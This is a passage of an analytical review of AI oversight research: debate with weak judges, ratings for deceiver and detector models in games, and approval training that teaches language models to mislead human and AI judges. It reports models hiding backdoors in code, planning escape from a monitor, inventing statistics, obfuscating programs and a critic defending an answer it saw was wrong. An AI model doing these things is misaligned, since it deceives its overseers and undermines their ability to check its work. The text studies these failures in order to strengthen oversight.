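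Elasky and colleagues compared this with two simpler arrangements. In consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer rather than an assigned one, and there is no critic. In the other, the judge works alone with only the task and the answer.

The programming tasks were 976 competition problems from a dataset called CodeContests+. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and must predict another grid exactly. Because proposers were right more often than not, Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Let A be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, R the number of wrong answers that it rejects, and E the total number of its errors. Then

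F1 for right answers = 2A / (2A + E)

F1 for wrong answers = 2R / (2R + E)

macro-F1 = the average of the two

A perfect judge has a macro-F1 of 1. If 74% of answers are right, a judge that accepts all of them is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.42, because its F1 for wrong answers is zero.

The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in percentage points. The last two columns follow from the published verdict shares.

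| Task | Debater / judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Change | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 61% | 33% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 49% | 22% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 70% | 47% |
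| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 42% | 42% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. A simpler judge prompt roughly halved the gain in the first row, to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more robust estimate, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

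Where debate helped, the reported fall in false acceptances was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, or 23 to 28 points as a share of wrong answers. The judges still accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers.

### Solving ability and the generator-verifier gap

The competence gap does not explain why debate helped some judges and not others. On the same programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more than its judge, and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its judge. But debate raised macro-F1 by 14 points in the Qwen pairing and by only about 1 point in the gpt-oss pairing. The judge's own solve rate does not predict the benefit either. Debate helped judges that solved 12.5%, 28.8% and 65.2% of the tasks, but not those that solved 52.0% and 59.0%.

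The generator-verifier gap, which is how much more accurate a model is at checking answers than at producing them, might also explain when debate helps. Elasky and colleagues reject this explanation because every critic had such a gap, including the two that didn't help. But the size of the gap fits the results better than they suggest. In the published figures, it was about 28, 18 and 16 points in the pairings where debate helped and about 12 and 11 points where it didn't, so a cutoff of 14 points would have sorted all five pairings correctly.

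The stronger objection is that the generator-verifier gap only compares a critic's skill at checking answers with its own skill at producing them. A critic can be much better at checking than at solving and still be no help to a judge that checks equally well.

A further experiment supports this objection. Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model but kept the same debates by Qwen3.5-122B, so the critic's generator-verifier gap did not change. Working alone, the new judge had a macro-F1 of 0.801, compared with 0.661 for the old one. When they read the debates, the two judges scored almost the same, 0.837 and 0.833. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the better judge had less to learn from the critic.

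### One pairing that improved and one that did not

The critic's stance can be scored in the same way as a judge's verdict. Comparing the critic with the judge working alone gives the critic-judge classification gap, the measure that Elasky and colleagues favour. These figures, again worked out from their verdict shares, cover the two pairings with almost equal competence gaps:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ | Macro-F1 |
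|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B judge alone | 64% | 6% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-122B critic | 27% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-35B judge after debate | 33% | 5% | 2.1 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-20B judge alone | 40% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120B critic | 53% | 4% | 1.6 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20B judge after debate | 42% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.79 |

The Qwen critic missed far fewer wrong answers than its judge did alone, and after reading the debate, the judge missed almost as few as the critic. The rise in d′ shows that the improvement came from better detection and not only from stricter judging.

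That distinction came up in a comment on the companion post by a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments. Macro-F1, the researcher pointed out, favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly balanced, which could make debate look better than consultancy even if both judges were guessing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, responded by reporting balanced accuracy, which does not have this problem. It rose by 13 to 14 points in the three pairings that debate had helped and hardly changed in the other two.

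In the gpt-oss pairing, the larger critic was a worse checker than the smaller judge. It accepted 53% of wrong answers, compared with 40% for the judge working alone. The judge did about as well with the debate as without it, and would have lost about 6 points of macro-F1 by adopting the critic's verdict every time.

### Does the judge have to check the critique?

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts to see how judges used the critiques and whether they did any work of their own, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. Where debate helped, judges did such work in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These judges often restated the debaters' claims instead of testing them.

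The drops are too large to be sampling noise, but no human had checked the labels, and the reviewer belongs to the same model family as one of the judges.

A lack of checking also probably did not cause the two failures. The gpt-oss critic was worse than the judge, so the judge had no better opinion to adopt. Checking may not have been necessary for the successes either, since a judge that simply copied the Qwen critic would have scored 0.86, slightly more than the actual judge's 0.83.

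The companion post, which Elasky and colleagues updated in June 2026, gives further evidence that judges defer. For Qwen3.5-35B, the judge's recall, a measure of how often its verdicts are right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This was the largest drop among the three code pairings, although the reviewer had credited this judge with checking nearly every time. Elasky and colleagues say the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". Answers that fool the critic are probably also harder for any judge, which would explain part of the drop.

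Three debates that Elasky and colleagues reproduce in full complicate the matter further. In one, a Qwen proposer wrote a program that was supposed to construct a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total, but the program accepted some totals that no tree can have. The full transcript shows that the critic endorsed the program. In its written reasoning, the critic derived the correct minimum total and recognized that the program might fail, then cited an instruction not to change position and decided to defend the program anyway. The judge tried a tree of three nodes with an impossible total of 3, saw that the program gave a wrong output, and ruled against both debaters. It may have got the idea from the critic's reasoning, which appears in the transcript before the critic's speech. Elasky and colleagues nevertheless present the debate as a success in which the critic supplied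 the correct minimum and the judge tested it.

The other success they present, on a logic puzzle, is similar. The critic raised an objection to a wrong answer, but then dismissed the objection and agreed with the answer. The judge used that same objection to reject the answer. Both judges did check for themselves, but they succeeded by overruling the critic.

In the failure that Elasky and colleagues present, a gpt-oss critic correctly rejected a program, but the judge accepted it. They write that the judge invented a special case for an input of zero, but the program in the full transcript does contain that case. The critic had attacked a formula that the program did not use. The judge checked this claim against the code and correctly found it false, though it would have reached the right verdict by trusting the critic. None of the models noticed the real fault, which is that the program's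 answer stays flat between powers of two and then doubles, while the true answer rises gradually.

This last case shows a limitation of the critic-judge classification gap. The critic is scored only on its stance, so it gets full credit for correctly rejecting a wrong answer even if its argument is bad. A judge that checks the argument may then accept the wrong answer.

### How much five pairings can show

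The critic-judge classification gap ranks the three successful pairings above the other two, but so does the size of the generator-verifier gap, and a measure unrelated to the outcome would do so one time in ten. The two unsuccessful pairings also lacked both a better critic and checking, so the data cannot show whether lacking only one would have been enough to make debate fail. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call their account a hypothesis.

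Changing only the judge gives stronger evidence, but from a single set of debates. Some of the link between the gap and the gain is also automatic, because a judge that does badly without a critic is further behind the critic and has more room to improve.

The choice of baseline also matters. In June, Elasky and colleagues added three mathematics pairings. Debate had not helped the gpt-oss models on code, but on mathematics their macro-F1 rose from 0.682 with consultancy to 0.746 with debate. The judge had scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so debate only undid the harm from consultancy.

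Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same problem with false acceptances. As a judge working alone, it accepted about 41% of wrong answers. The proposer's defence in consultancy raised this to 70%, and debate lowered it only to 47%. Debate still made the judge much more accurate overall, because it reduced the share of right answers rejected from about 35% when the judge worked alone to about 1%. But an overseer concerned mainly with wrong answers being accepted would have been slightly safer with the judge alone.

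Earlier results were less favourable. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, partly because judges endorsed plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong. They attributed one especially bad result to the benchmark's faulty tests and ambiguous task descriptions, which is a reason to discount that result but not all the others.

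### What an adversarial version would have to measure

The proposer tried to answer correctly and then defended its answer. Its instructions encouraged it to defend its mistakes, but nothing made it favour mistakes that are hard to detect, and nobody had trained it to deceive. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected that the protocol looked more like a grader with extra steps than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial.

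Even this proposer could influence a weak judge. When Elasky and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the later speeches as well as the critic's opening statement, 104 verdicts changed from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from about 32% to 43%, while fewer right answers were rejected. In the other four pairings, the later speeches left about 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. One critique without a reply from the proposer was therefore about as useful as the full debate, and it gave the policy less opportunity to persuade.

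An adversarial test would need to measure the critic on wrong answers that a policy designed or selected to pass. The Qwen critic accepted 27% of ordinary wrong answers. If a policy could try three independent wrong answers and submit one that the critic accepted, it would succeed about 61% of the time, close to the 64% of wrong answers that the unaided judge accepted. The critic's advantage could therefore disappear without any change in how many problems the policy or the judge can solve.

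The judge would also have to assess the same answers alone, because a flaw hidden from the critic isn't necessarily hidden from the judge. Testing the judge with and without the policy's replies would then separate the effects of persuasion from those of obfuscation. The judge's verdicts would need to be scored separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong, because if the judge defers to the critic, the policy only has to fool the critic.

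The behaviour reviews suggest how a policy might mislead a critic. In 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where a critic endorsed a wrong answer, it had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer within it. An adversarial policy would choose its framing for this purpose. The critic was also a copy of the proposer, so the two probably shared blind spots. A proper test would include critics from other model families.

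## Separate ratings for deceivers and detectors in four games

The proposers in the critic experiments were trying to be right, whereas Engels and colleagues told models to evade an overseer, or to act as the overseer, in four games. They call the deceiver the Houdini and the detector the Guard, and they gave every model a separate rating for each role. The two ratings rose with general capability at different rates, and which role gained more depended on the game, so the competence gap alone is not enough to predict the outcome.

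### From a grid of win rates to two ratings

The experiments used 14 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to the version of ChatGPT-4o available in early 2025. Suppose a small grid shows how often each of two Guards won:

| | Houdini 1 | Houdini 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 76% | 50% |
| Guard B | 50% | 24% |

Under the Elo rule, a 76% win rate means a lead of 200 points. Guard A is therefore level with Houdini 2 and 200 points above Houdini 1, while Guard B is level with Houdini 1 and 200 points below Houdini 2. These four ratings reproduce the grid exactly. Real grids usually can't be matched exactly, because 14 models produce 196 win rates but have only 28 ratings. Engels and colleagues chose the ratings whose predicted win rates were closest to the observed ones, measured by cross-entropy, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities.

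The difference between a Guard's rating and a Houdini's rating predicts the winner almost by definition, because the ratings are fitted to the game results. A more informative test is whether a model's general capability predicts its two ratings. As a proxy for general capability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. They call the proxy imperfect. One problem is that people may vote for answers because they are convincing, so a higher Arena score may partly reflect greater persuasiveness.

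Their model of how a game rating E depends on the general rating g has a floor, a slope and a ceiling:

E(g) = E₁ when g ≤ g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂

E(g) = E₂ when g ≥ g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game sensibly, and small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general rating adds α points to the game rating. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows.

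Engels and colleagues tested this shape on a simple counting game in which two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. A player who always leaves a multiple of five cannot lose. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the ratings of these programs showed all three phases, reaching the ceiling once models had found the winning strategy. For the oversight games, the researchers used a statistical criterion that penalizes unnecessary parameters to decide whether each line needed a floor or a ceiling.

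### Four games with different slopes

In Mafia, the five villagers are the Guards and the one secret killer is the Houdini. Both ratings rose roughly linearly with general capability, but the Guards' rating rose faster.

In Debate, the judge is the Guard and both debaters are Houdinis. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general capability while the debaters' rating stayed nearly flat. Two other datasets gave similar results, but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither rating changed much.

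In Backdoor Code, the Houdini submits a program with a hidden fault and the Guard decides whether it is suspicious. Here the Houdini's rating rose faster than the Guard's, which was nearly flat. But the Houdinis started well behind, and even the strongest did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest Guards.

Wargames is a simulated story in which an AI system, the Houdini, tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor, the Guard, tries to stop it. A third model, the Narrator, describes what happens each month and decides after five months whether the Houdini has escaped. The Guard's rating rose with general capability, but the Houdini's was almost constant.

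The last column of this table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the target Houdini has a general rating 400 points above the starting Guard's:

| Game | Guard's rating | Houdini's rating | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Nearly flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Nearly flat | 9.4% |

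These estimates are for nested oversight, in which the starting Guard may reach its target through a chain of intermediate models.

### Why the same gap gives different results

The simplest case is a single game between a Guard with general rating g and a Houdini that is Δ points stronger. The Guard's disadvantage in game rating is

disadvantage = [E_H(g) − E_G(g)] + m_H Δ

The bracketed term is the lead that a Houdini would have over a Guard of the same general ability. The slope of the Houdini's line, m_H, determines how much a gap in general ability adds to that lead. A gap of 400 multiplies the odds against the Guard by ten if m_H is 1, but a gap of any size adds nothing if m_H is zero.

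Debate and Wargames have the highest and lowest success rates in the table, even though both have nearly flat Houdini lines. The difference must come mainly from the bracket, which depends heavily on each game's rules. A judge who picks a side at random wins half of debates, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. A Guard in Wargames has no such guarantee. If the Houdini line were perfectly flat, the starting Guard would win at most 9.4% of its games, even against a Houdini of its own general ability.

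The results of Wargames also depend on the Narrator. Engels and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for this role throughout, and the same invented scientist turned up in 12% of its stories. They suggest that similar strategies across models may explain why stronger Houdinis do not win more often. Another possible explanation for the flat line is that the Narrator cannot distinguish a good plan from a mediocre one. Telling the Narrator to be strict and limiting each player to five actions did not change the result much.

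In nested oversight, a trusted Guard first oversees a slightly stronger model. If it succeeds, that model becomes the Guard for the next one, and so on until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

More steps make each game easier but add opportunities to fail. Suppose both lines have a slope of 1 and Guards are rated 300 points above Houdinis of equal general ability. If one step covers a gap of 400, the Guard faces a Houdini rated 100 points higher and wins 36% of the time. With two steps, the Guard is rated 100 points higher in each game and wins 64% of the time, so the chain succeeds 41% of the time. Three steps reduce this to 38%. Without the Guards' 300-point advantage, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

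The percentages in the table use the best number of steps for each game. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number increases with the gap because each promoted model gains more as a Guard than the next target gains as a Houdini. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but the best number falls back to one for larger gaps because the Houdini's line is steeper and eventually overtakes the Guard's.

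All of these percentages are extrapolations rather than measured win rates. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so no Guard played a Houdini 400 points above it. The 10.0% for Backdoor Code extrapolates especially far, since Guards won about half their games or more even in the most lopsided pairings. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without reaching a ceiling and that the outcome of one step does not affect the next. They also assume that winning a game is enough to make the stronger model trustworthy, but catching a model in a lie does not make it honest.

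The table is still evidence against making predictions from the competence gap alone, because a prediction would need at least the Houdini's slope and the starting difference between the two roles, and both vary by game. But it does not show that persuasion and detection explain the variation, because each rating also reflects other abilities and the rules of the game.

### A better programmer or a better deceiver

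Backdoor Code shows the problem most clearly. A Houdini wins only if its program works as required and the Guard fails to flag it:

P(Houdini wins) = P(program works) × P(Guard misses a working program)

Suppose a weak Houdini produces a working entry 30% of the time and a strong one 80% of the time, and the Guard misses half the working entries of each. The weak Houdini then wins 15% of its games and the strong one 40%, a gap of about 230 rating points. The whole gap comes from programming skill, because the strong Houdini hides its faults no better than the weak one.

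Engels and colleagues found that more capable models produced more working entries, but that these entries were no more likely to get past the Guard. The steep Houdini slope therefore reflects growing competence at the task and gives no evidence of growing skill at concealment. This supports the competence gap as part of the explanation, since a more capable policy can still get more faults past an overseer by producing more faults that work.

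It also makes the straight-line forecast of 10.0% doubtful, because that forecast assumes the Houdini's rating keeps rising at the same rate. Once nearly every entry works, better programming can't raise the rating much. In the example, a Houdini whose entries always worked would win 50% of its games and would need better concealment to win more.

Concealment might still improve with capability in harder settings. Engels and colleagues describe many of the faults as obvious to people, and their Houdinis followed a prompt and had no training in deception. A test with mostly obvious faults may not show which models are better at hiding subtle ones.

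The Guard's rating has a similar weakness, because the scoring does not penalize flagging a sound program. A Guard that flagged everything would win every game, so the rating cannot separate a better ability to tell faulty programs from sound ones from a greater readiness to flag. The Guard's nearly flat line might mean that stronger models are hardly better at finding faults, or that weaker models flag more programs regardless of their content. Broken entries also make Guards look more alike than they are, because every Guard wins those games.

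### Both debaters share one rating

In Debate, the Houdini's rating covers both debaters, including the one defending the right answer. If both become more persuasive by the same amount, the judge makes the same number of mistakes and the rating doesn't change. The line could therefore be flat even though both debaters became much more persuasive.

Engels and colleagues call the flat line an expected result of setting debaters against each other. They also suggest that a specialized overseer might remain effective against extremely persuasive agents, but that does not follow, since Khan and colleagues' judges became less accurate as an unopposed consultant became more persuasive. Measuring that danger in Debate would require rating the dishonest debater separately while keeping the honest one fixed.

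The flat line also doesn't confirm that better debaters help judges. If they did, judges would make fewer mistakes as general capability rose, and the Houdini's rating would fall. Engels and colleagues did not see such a fall on the hidden-story questions from QuALITY, the dataset on which Khan and colleagues had found a benefit. But they used only 20 questions from each dataset, so they could easily have missed a small fall.

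The rise in the judge's rating is ambiguous too. A capable model can answer many TruthfulQA questions without the debate, so a stronger judge could win more debates without being any better at evaluating arguments. The judge's slope may therefore measure its ability to answer the questions as well as its ability to detect deception.

### Did deception and detection improve together?

In the Mafia games, both skills improved and detection improved faster. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso nearly reached the opposite conclusion with *Among Us*. They rated 18 models over 2,054 games, each with two impostors and five crewmates. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the rest, but smaller models and models without reasoning training were comparable to them at detection.

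However, the crewmates' rating measures more than detection. Crewmates also win by finishing all their tasks and lose if the game reaches its limit of 50 steps, so a slow crewmate can lose points even without believing any lies.

Team size may also exaggerate the difference. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso assigned models to the seven places at random, so a model was one of two impostors or one of five crewmates. If a team is as strong as the average of its members, a model that is 100 points better than average in both roles raises an impostor team by 50 points and a crewmate team by only 20. Its deception rating will then be higher than its detection rating, even though the model is equally good at both.

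In 400 games between two open models, Llama 3.3 70B did better as the impostor and the smaller Phi-4 did better as the crewmate. Team size cannot explain this result, because it can shrink a model's advantage but not reverse it. A difference in how quickly the models finish tasks could still explain it.

Neither of the other two recent studies shows whether the two skills improve together. *WOLF* starts from the hypothesis that deception scales faster than detection, but its 100 games do not compare models of different capability. The werewolves won 70 of those games and the villagers won 10. Players were poor at detecting deception. Given a deceptive and a non-deceptive statement, they were more suspicious of the deceptive one only 55% to 58% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2 to 0.3.

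Even that figure is hard to interpret, because *WOLF* relied on speakers to label their own statements. Villagers, who had no hidden identity to protect, labeled 71% of their own statements deceptive, close to the werewolves' 76%. The abstract gives 31% for werewolves, which does not match. When players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, but about 70% of all statements carried that label, so flagging at random would have done almost as well.

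Kao, Vats and Davis used one player model and one detector, so they could not measure how either skill changes with capability. Their detector named at least one of the two mafia players in 52% of transcripts from model games and 59% of transcripts from human games. Random guessing would score about 38% and 40%, respectively. The difference of about 6 points is within the range of chance, and it reversed on the fourth day of play, for which there were only nine model transcripts and eight human ones. By the published averages, a game between models ran to about 29,500 words and a game between people to about 430, so the detector's lower score on model games may be due more to the volume of text than to the quality of the lies.

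A group can also fail to catch a deceiver because the player who knows the truth does not share it. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* therefore scores disclosure separately from detection. GPT-5 Mini almost always disclosed in the first round of discussion, whereas in 70% of its games Llama 3.1 8B never revealed that it was the detective. Larger models did not consistently do better across deception, detection and disclosure.

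The clearest evidence that deception and detection can improve together is older. O'Gara (2023), in *Hoodwinked*, had four OpenAI models play a game in which one player secretly kills others in a locked house. After each murder, the survivors discuss who did it and vote on whom to banish. O'Gara's main finding was that more advanced killers escaped banishment more often, in 18 of 24 comparisons. But the full grid also shows that more advanced innocents caught more killers. Averaging its results for the two GPT-3 models and for the two later ones gives these banishment rates:

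| | GPT-3 innocents | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 innocents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 killers | 44% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 killers | 20% | 40% |

The banishment rate fell by more than half when only the killers improved, rose to 70% when only the innocents improved, and hardly changed when both improved.

Some of the killers' improvement probably came from persuasion. More advanced killers were no more careful to avoid witnesses, but players who had not seen the murder voted against them less often in 19 of 24 comparisons. O'Gara also found that discussion reduced how often witnesses played by GPT-3 Curie voted correctly, from 82% to 70%, even though they already knew the killer's identity. Discussion still helped the group, raising the banishment rate from 33% to 55%, because players who had seen nothing could learn from those who had.

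Deception and detection were less evenly matched in the most advanced model. GPT-4 innocents banished GPT-3.5 killers in 46% of games but GPT-4 killers in 26%. Each pairing had only 50 or 100 games, and GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures of the killer's performance, so this one result is weak evidence that deception was improving faster than detection.

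## Policies trained on the approval of human raters and judge models

The models in those games lied because their instructions or the rules called for it. Approval training can lead models to lie without any such instruction, because it rewards whatever the judge accepts.

Suppose a policy writes many answers to one problem, and training makes a type of answer more common whenever the judge accepts it at a higher rate than the policy's average. At the start, 20% of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Another 70% contain obvious errors, which the judge accepts 10% of the time. The remaining 10% contain well-presented errors, which it accepts 70% of the time. The average acceptance rate is 32%, so right answers and well-presented errors both become more common. Once right answers raise the average above 70%, well-presented errors become less common.

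If the policy cannot solve the problem at all, it produces no right answers that could displace the well-presented errors. If its answers are initially 90% obvious errors and 10% well-presented ones, the acceptance rate rises from 16% towards 70% during training, while accuracy stays at zero.

### Human judges with a few minutes per answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models. In RLHF, people rate outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the policy is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The researchers say theirs was the first systematic study of the problem and that it took 150 hours of human judging.

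Wen and colleagues trained a policy to answer questions about passages from QuALITY. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model based on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected, and once with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Wen and colleagues also trained a policy to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They based this reward on the behavior of human judges, who in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

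The 35 people who judged the answers could read the passage, unlike the judges in the hidden-story debates, but they had only three minutes for a text of about 5,000 tokens. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own tests.

Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but it changed the verdicts considerably:

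| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise. In the first row, judges choosing between two answers ended up wrong more than half the time.

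The figures also help show whether judges became more lenient or worse at telling right from wrong. Accepting one more wrong answer raises both approval and the number of errors. Accepting one more right answer raises approval but removes an error. If the policy's accuracy stays the same, then, as shares of all answers,

extra wrong answers accepted = ½ (rise in approval + rise in error rate)

extra right answers accepted = ½ (rise in approval − rise in error rate)

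For programs, this gives about 14 points more accepted wrong answers and almost no more accepted right ones. For questions, when the reward was based on earlier verdicts, judges accepted about 11 points more wrong answers and 5 points fewer right ones. Greater leniency alone would have raised both. Discriminability therefore fell in the question experiment and probably in the programming one too, although these estimates ignore the small changes in accuracy.

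The outputs suggest how this happened. In the question task, the trained policy invented statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support its answer, and contradicted itself less often. In the programming task, its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which this report counts as obfuscation, whatever caused it. Judges who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, and the policy's wrong programs often passed all of them. In one published example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the earlier policy's passed 58.3%, but only the trained policy's program passed every test the judges wrote.

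Judges tried at least as hard on the trained policy's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the policies became more accurate and misled judges far less often when they were wrong.

How far the results apply to ordinary RLHF is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs. They argue that these made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.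 If their critique is right, the table is still evidence of what a badly flawed reward can do to human verdicts, but it is a poor guide to how often standard training has this effect.

Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, designed to detect intended deception. Earlier researchers had used this method on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its prompt, and it reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.993. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the approval-trained policy, the probe did little better than chance, even with the best of the many settings Wen and colleagues tried.

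One possible reason is that the two policies differ internally. A model trained to insert flaws on a trigger may represent that it is doing so, whereas a policy that has learned which arguments people accept may have no such representation for a probe to find. The critique of the training setup also applies here, since the probe was applied to policies produced by that training.

### The policy-judge gap or the judge alone

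In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used language models as judges and varied their skill, which Wen and colleagues had not done. Wang compared two explanations for how fast and how far approval training exploits a judge. One is that this depends on the gap in capability between policy and judge, and the other is that it depends on the judge alone.

The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They solved word problems from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics, and got 33% and 61% right before the approval training. Each judge read a problem and a proposed solution, without the reference answer, and said whether the final answer was correct. The policy wrote eight solutions per problem, and training favoured those that made the judge more confident that the answer was correct, while the judge stayed unchanged. Wang tested 12 combinations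 of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each.

Wang measured each judge's skill by its AUC on the starting policy's solutions, which is the chance that the judge scores a random correct solution higher than a random incorrect one. AUCs in the study ranged from 0.677 to 0.885, which correspond to d′ values of about 0.65 and 1.7 under the usual assumptions.

To measure how far training had exploited the judge, Wang set an acceptance threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of right solutions before training. If F₀ is the share of wrong solutions above the threshold at the start and F is the share later on, then

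fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong solutions at first and 60% later, its fooled fraction is 0.5, because the increase of 40 percentage points is half of the 80% it initially rejected. Subtracting the initial rate, F₀, keeps the judge's original mistakes from counting as exploitation.

The gap is defined as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead of the policy, so the gap account predicts slower and shallower exploitation. The table lists the combinations from the highest AUC to the lowest. The final fooled fraction is the average over training steps 101 to 150.

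| Judge | Policy | Judge AUC | Gap | Steps until fooled fraction reaches 0.5 | Final fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.75 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 2.38 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 2.29 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |
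| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.87 | 39 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 1.86 | 19 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.41 | 30 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.39 | 46 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.29 | 21 | 0.97 |

The 192 in the first row is an estimate from a statistical model, because three of the four runs ended before the fooled fraction reached 0.5.

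Judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less often in the end. The rank correlation between AUC and the final fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between AUC and the gap was −0.30, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.34, which includes zero. Within each family of judges, the larger model was also fooled less often.

Wang chose two comparisons of how quickly judges were fooled before running the relevant experiments. One compared the 3B Qwen judge, paired with the 0.5B policy, to the 7B Qwen judge, paired with the 1.5B policy. The 3B judge was further ahead of its policy, with a gap of 2.40 compared with 1.49, so the gap account predicts that it should have taken at least as long to reach a given fooled fraction. But its fooled fraction reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. The size of this difference depends on the threshold, because 0.5 is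 just above the level at which the 7B judge settled. At a threshold of 0.3, the 3B judge's fooled fraction got there 2.6 times sooner. The other comparison also went against the gap account.

The results favour the judge account, but Wang could not formally separate the two. For a given policy, the gap is the logit of the judge's AUC minus a constant, so it ranks the judges in the same order as AUC does. The two rankings can differ only across policies, and there were only two policies. For the final fooled fraction, the difference between the correlations was −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. For speed, neither measure's correlation was clearly different from zero. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 12 combinations share policies and judges.

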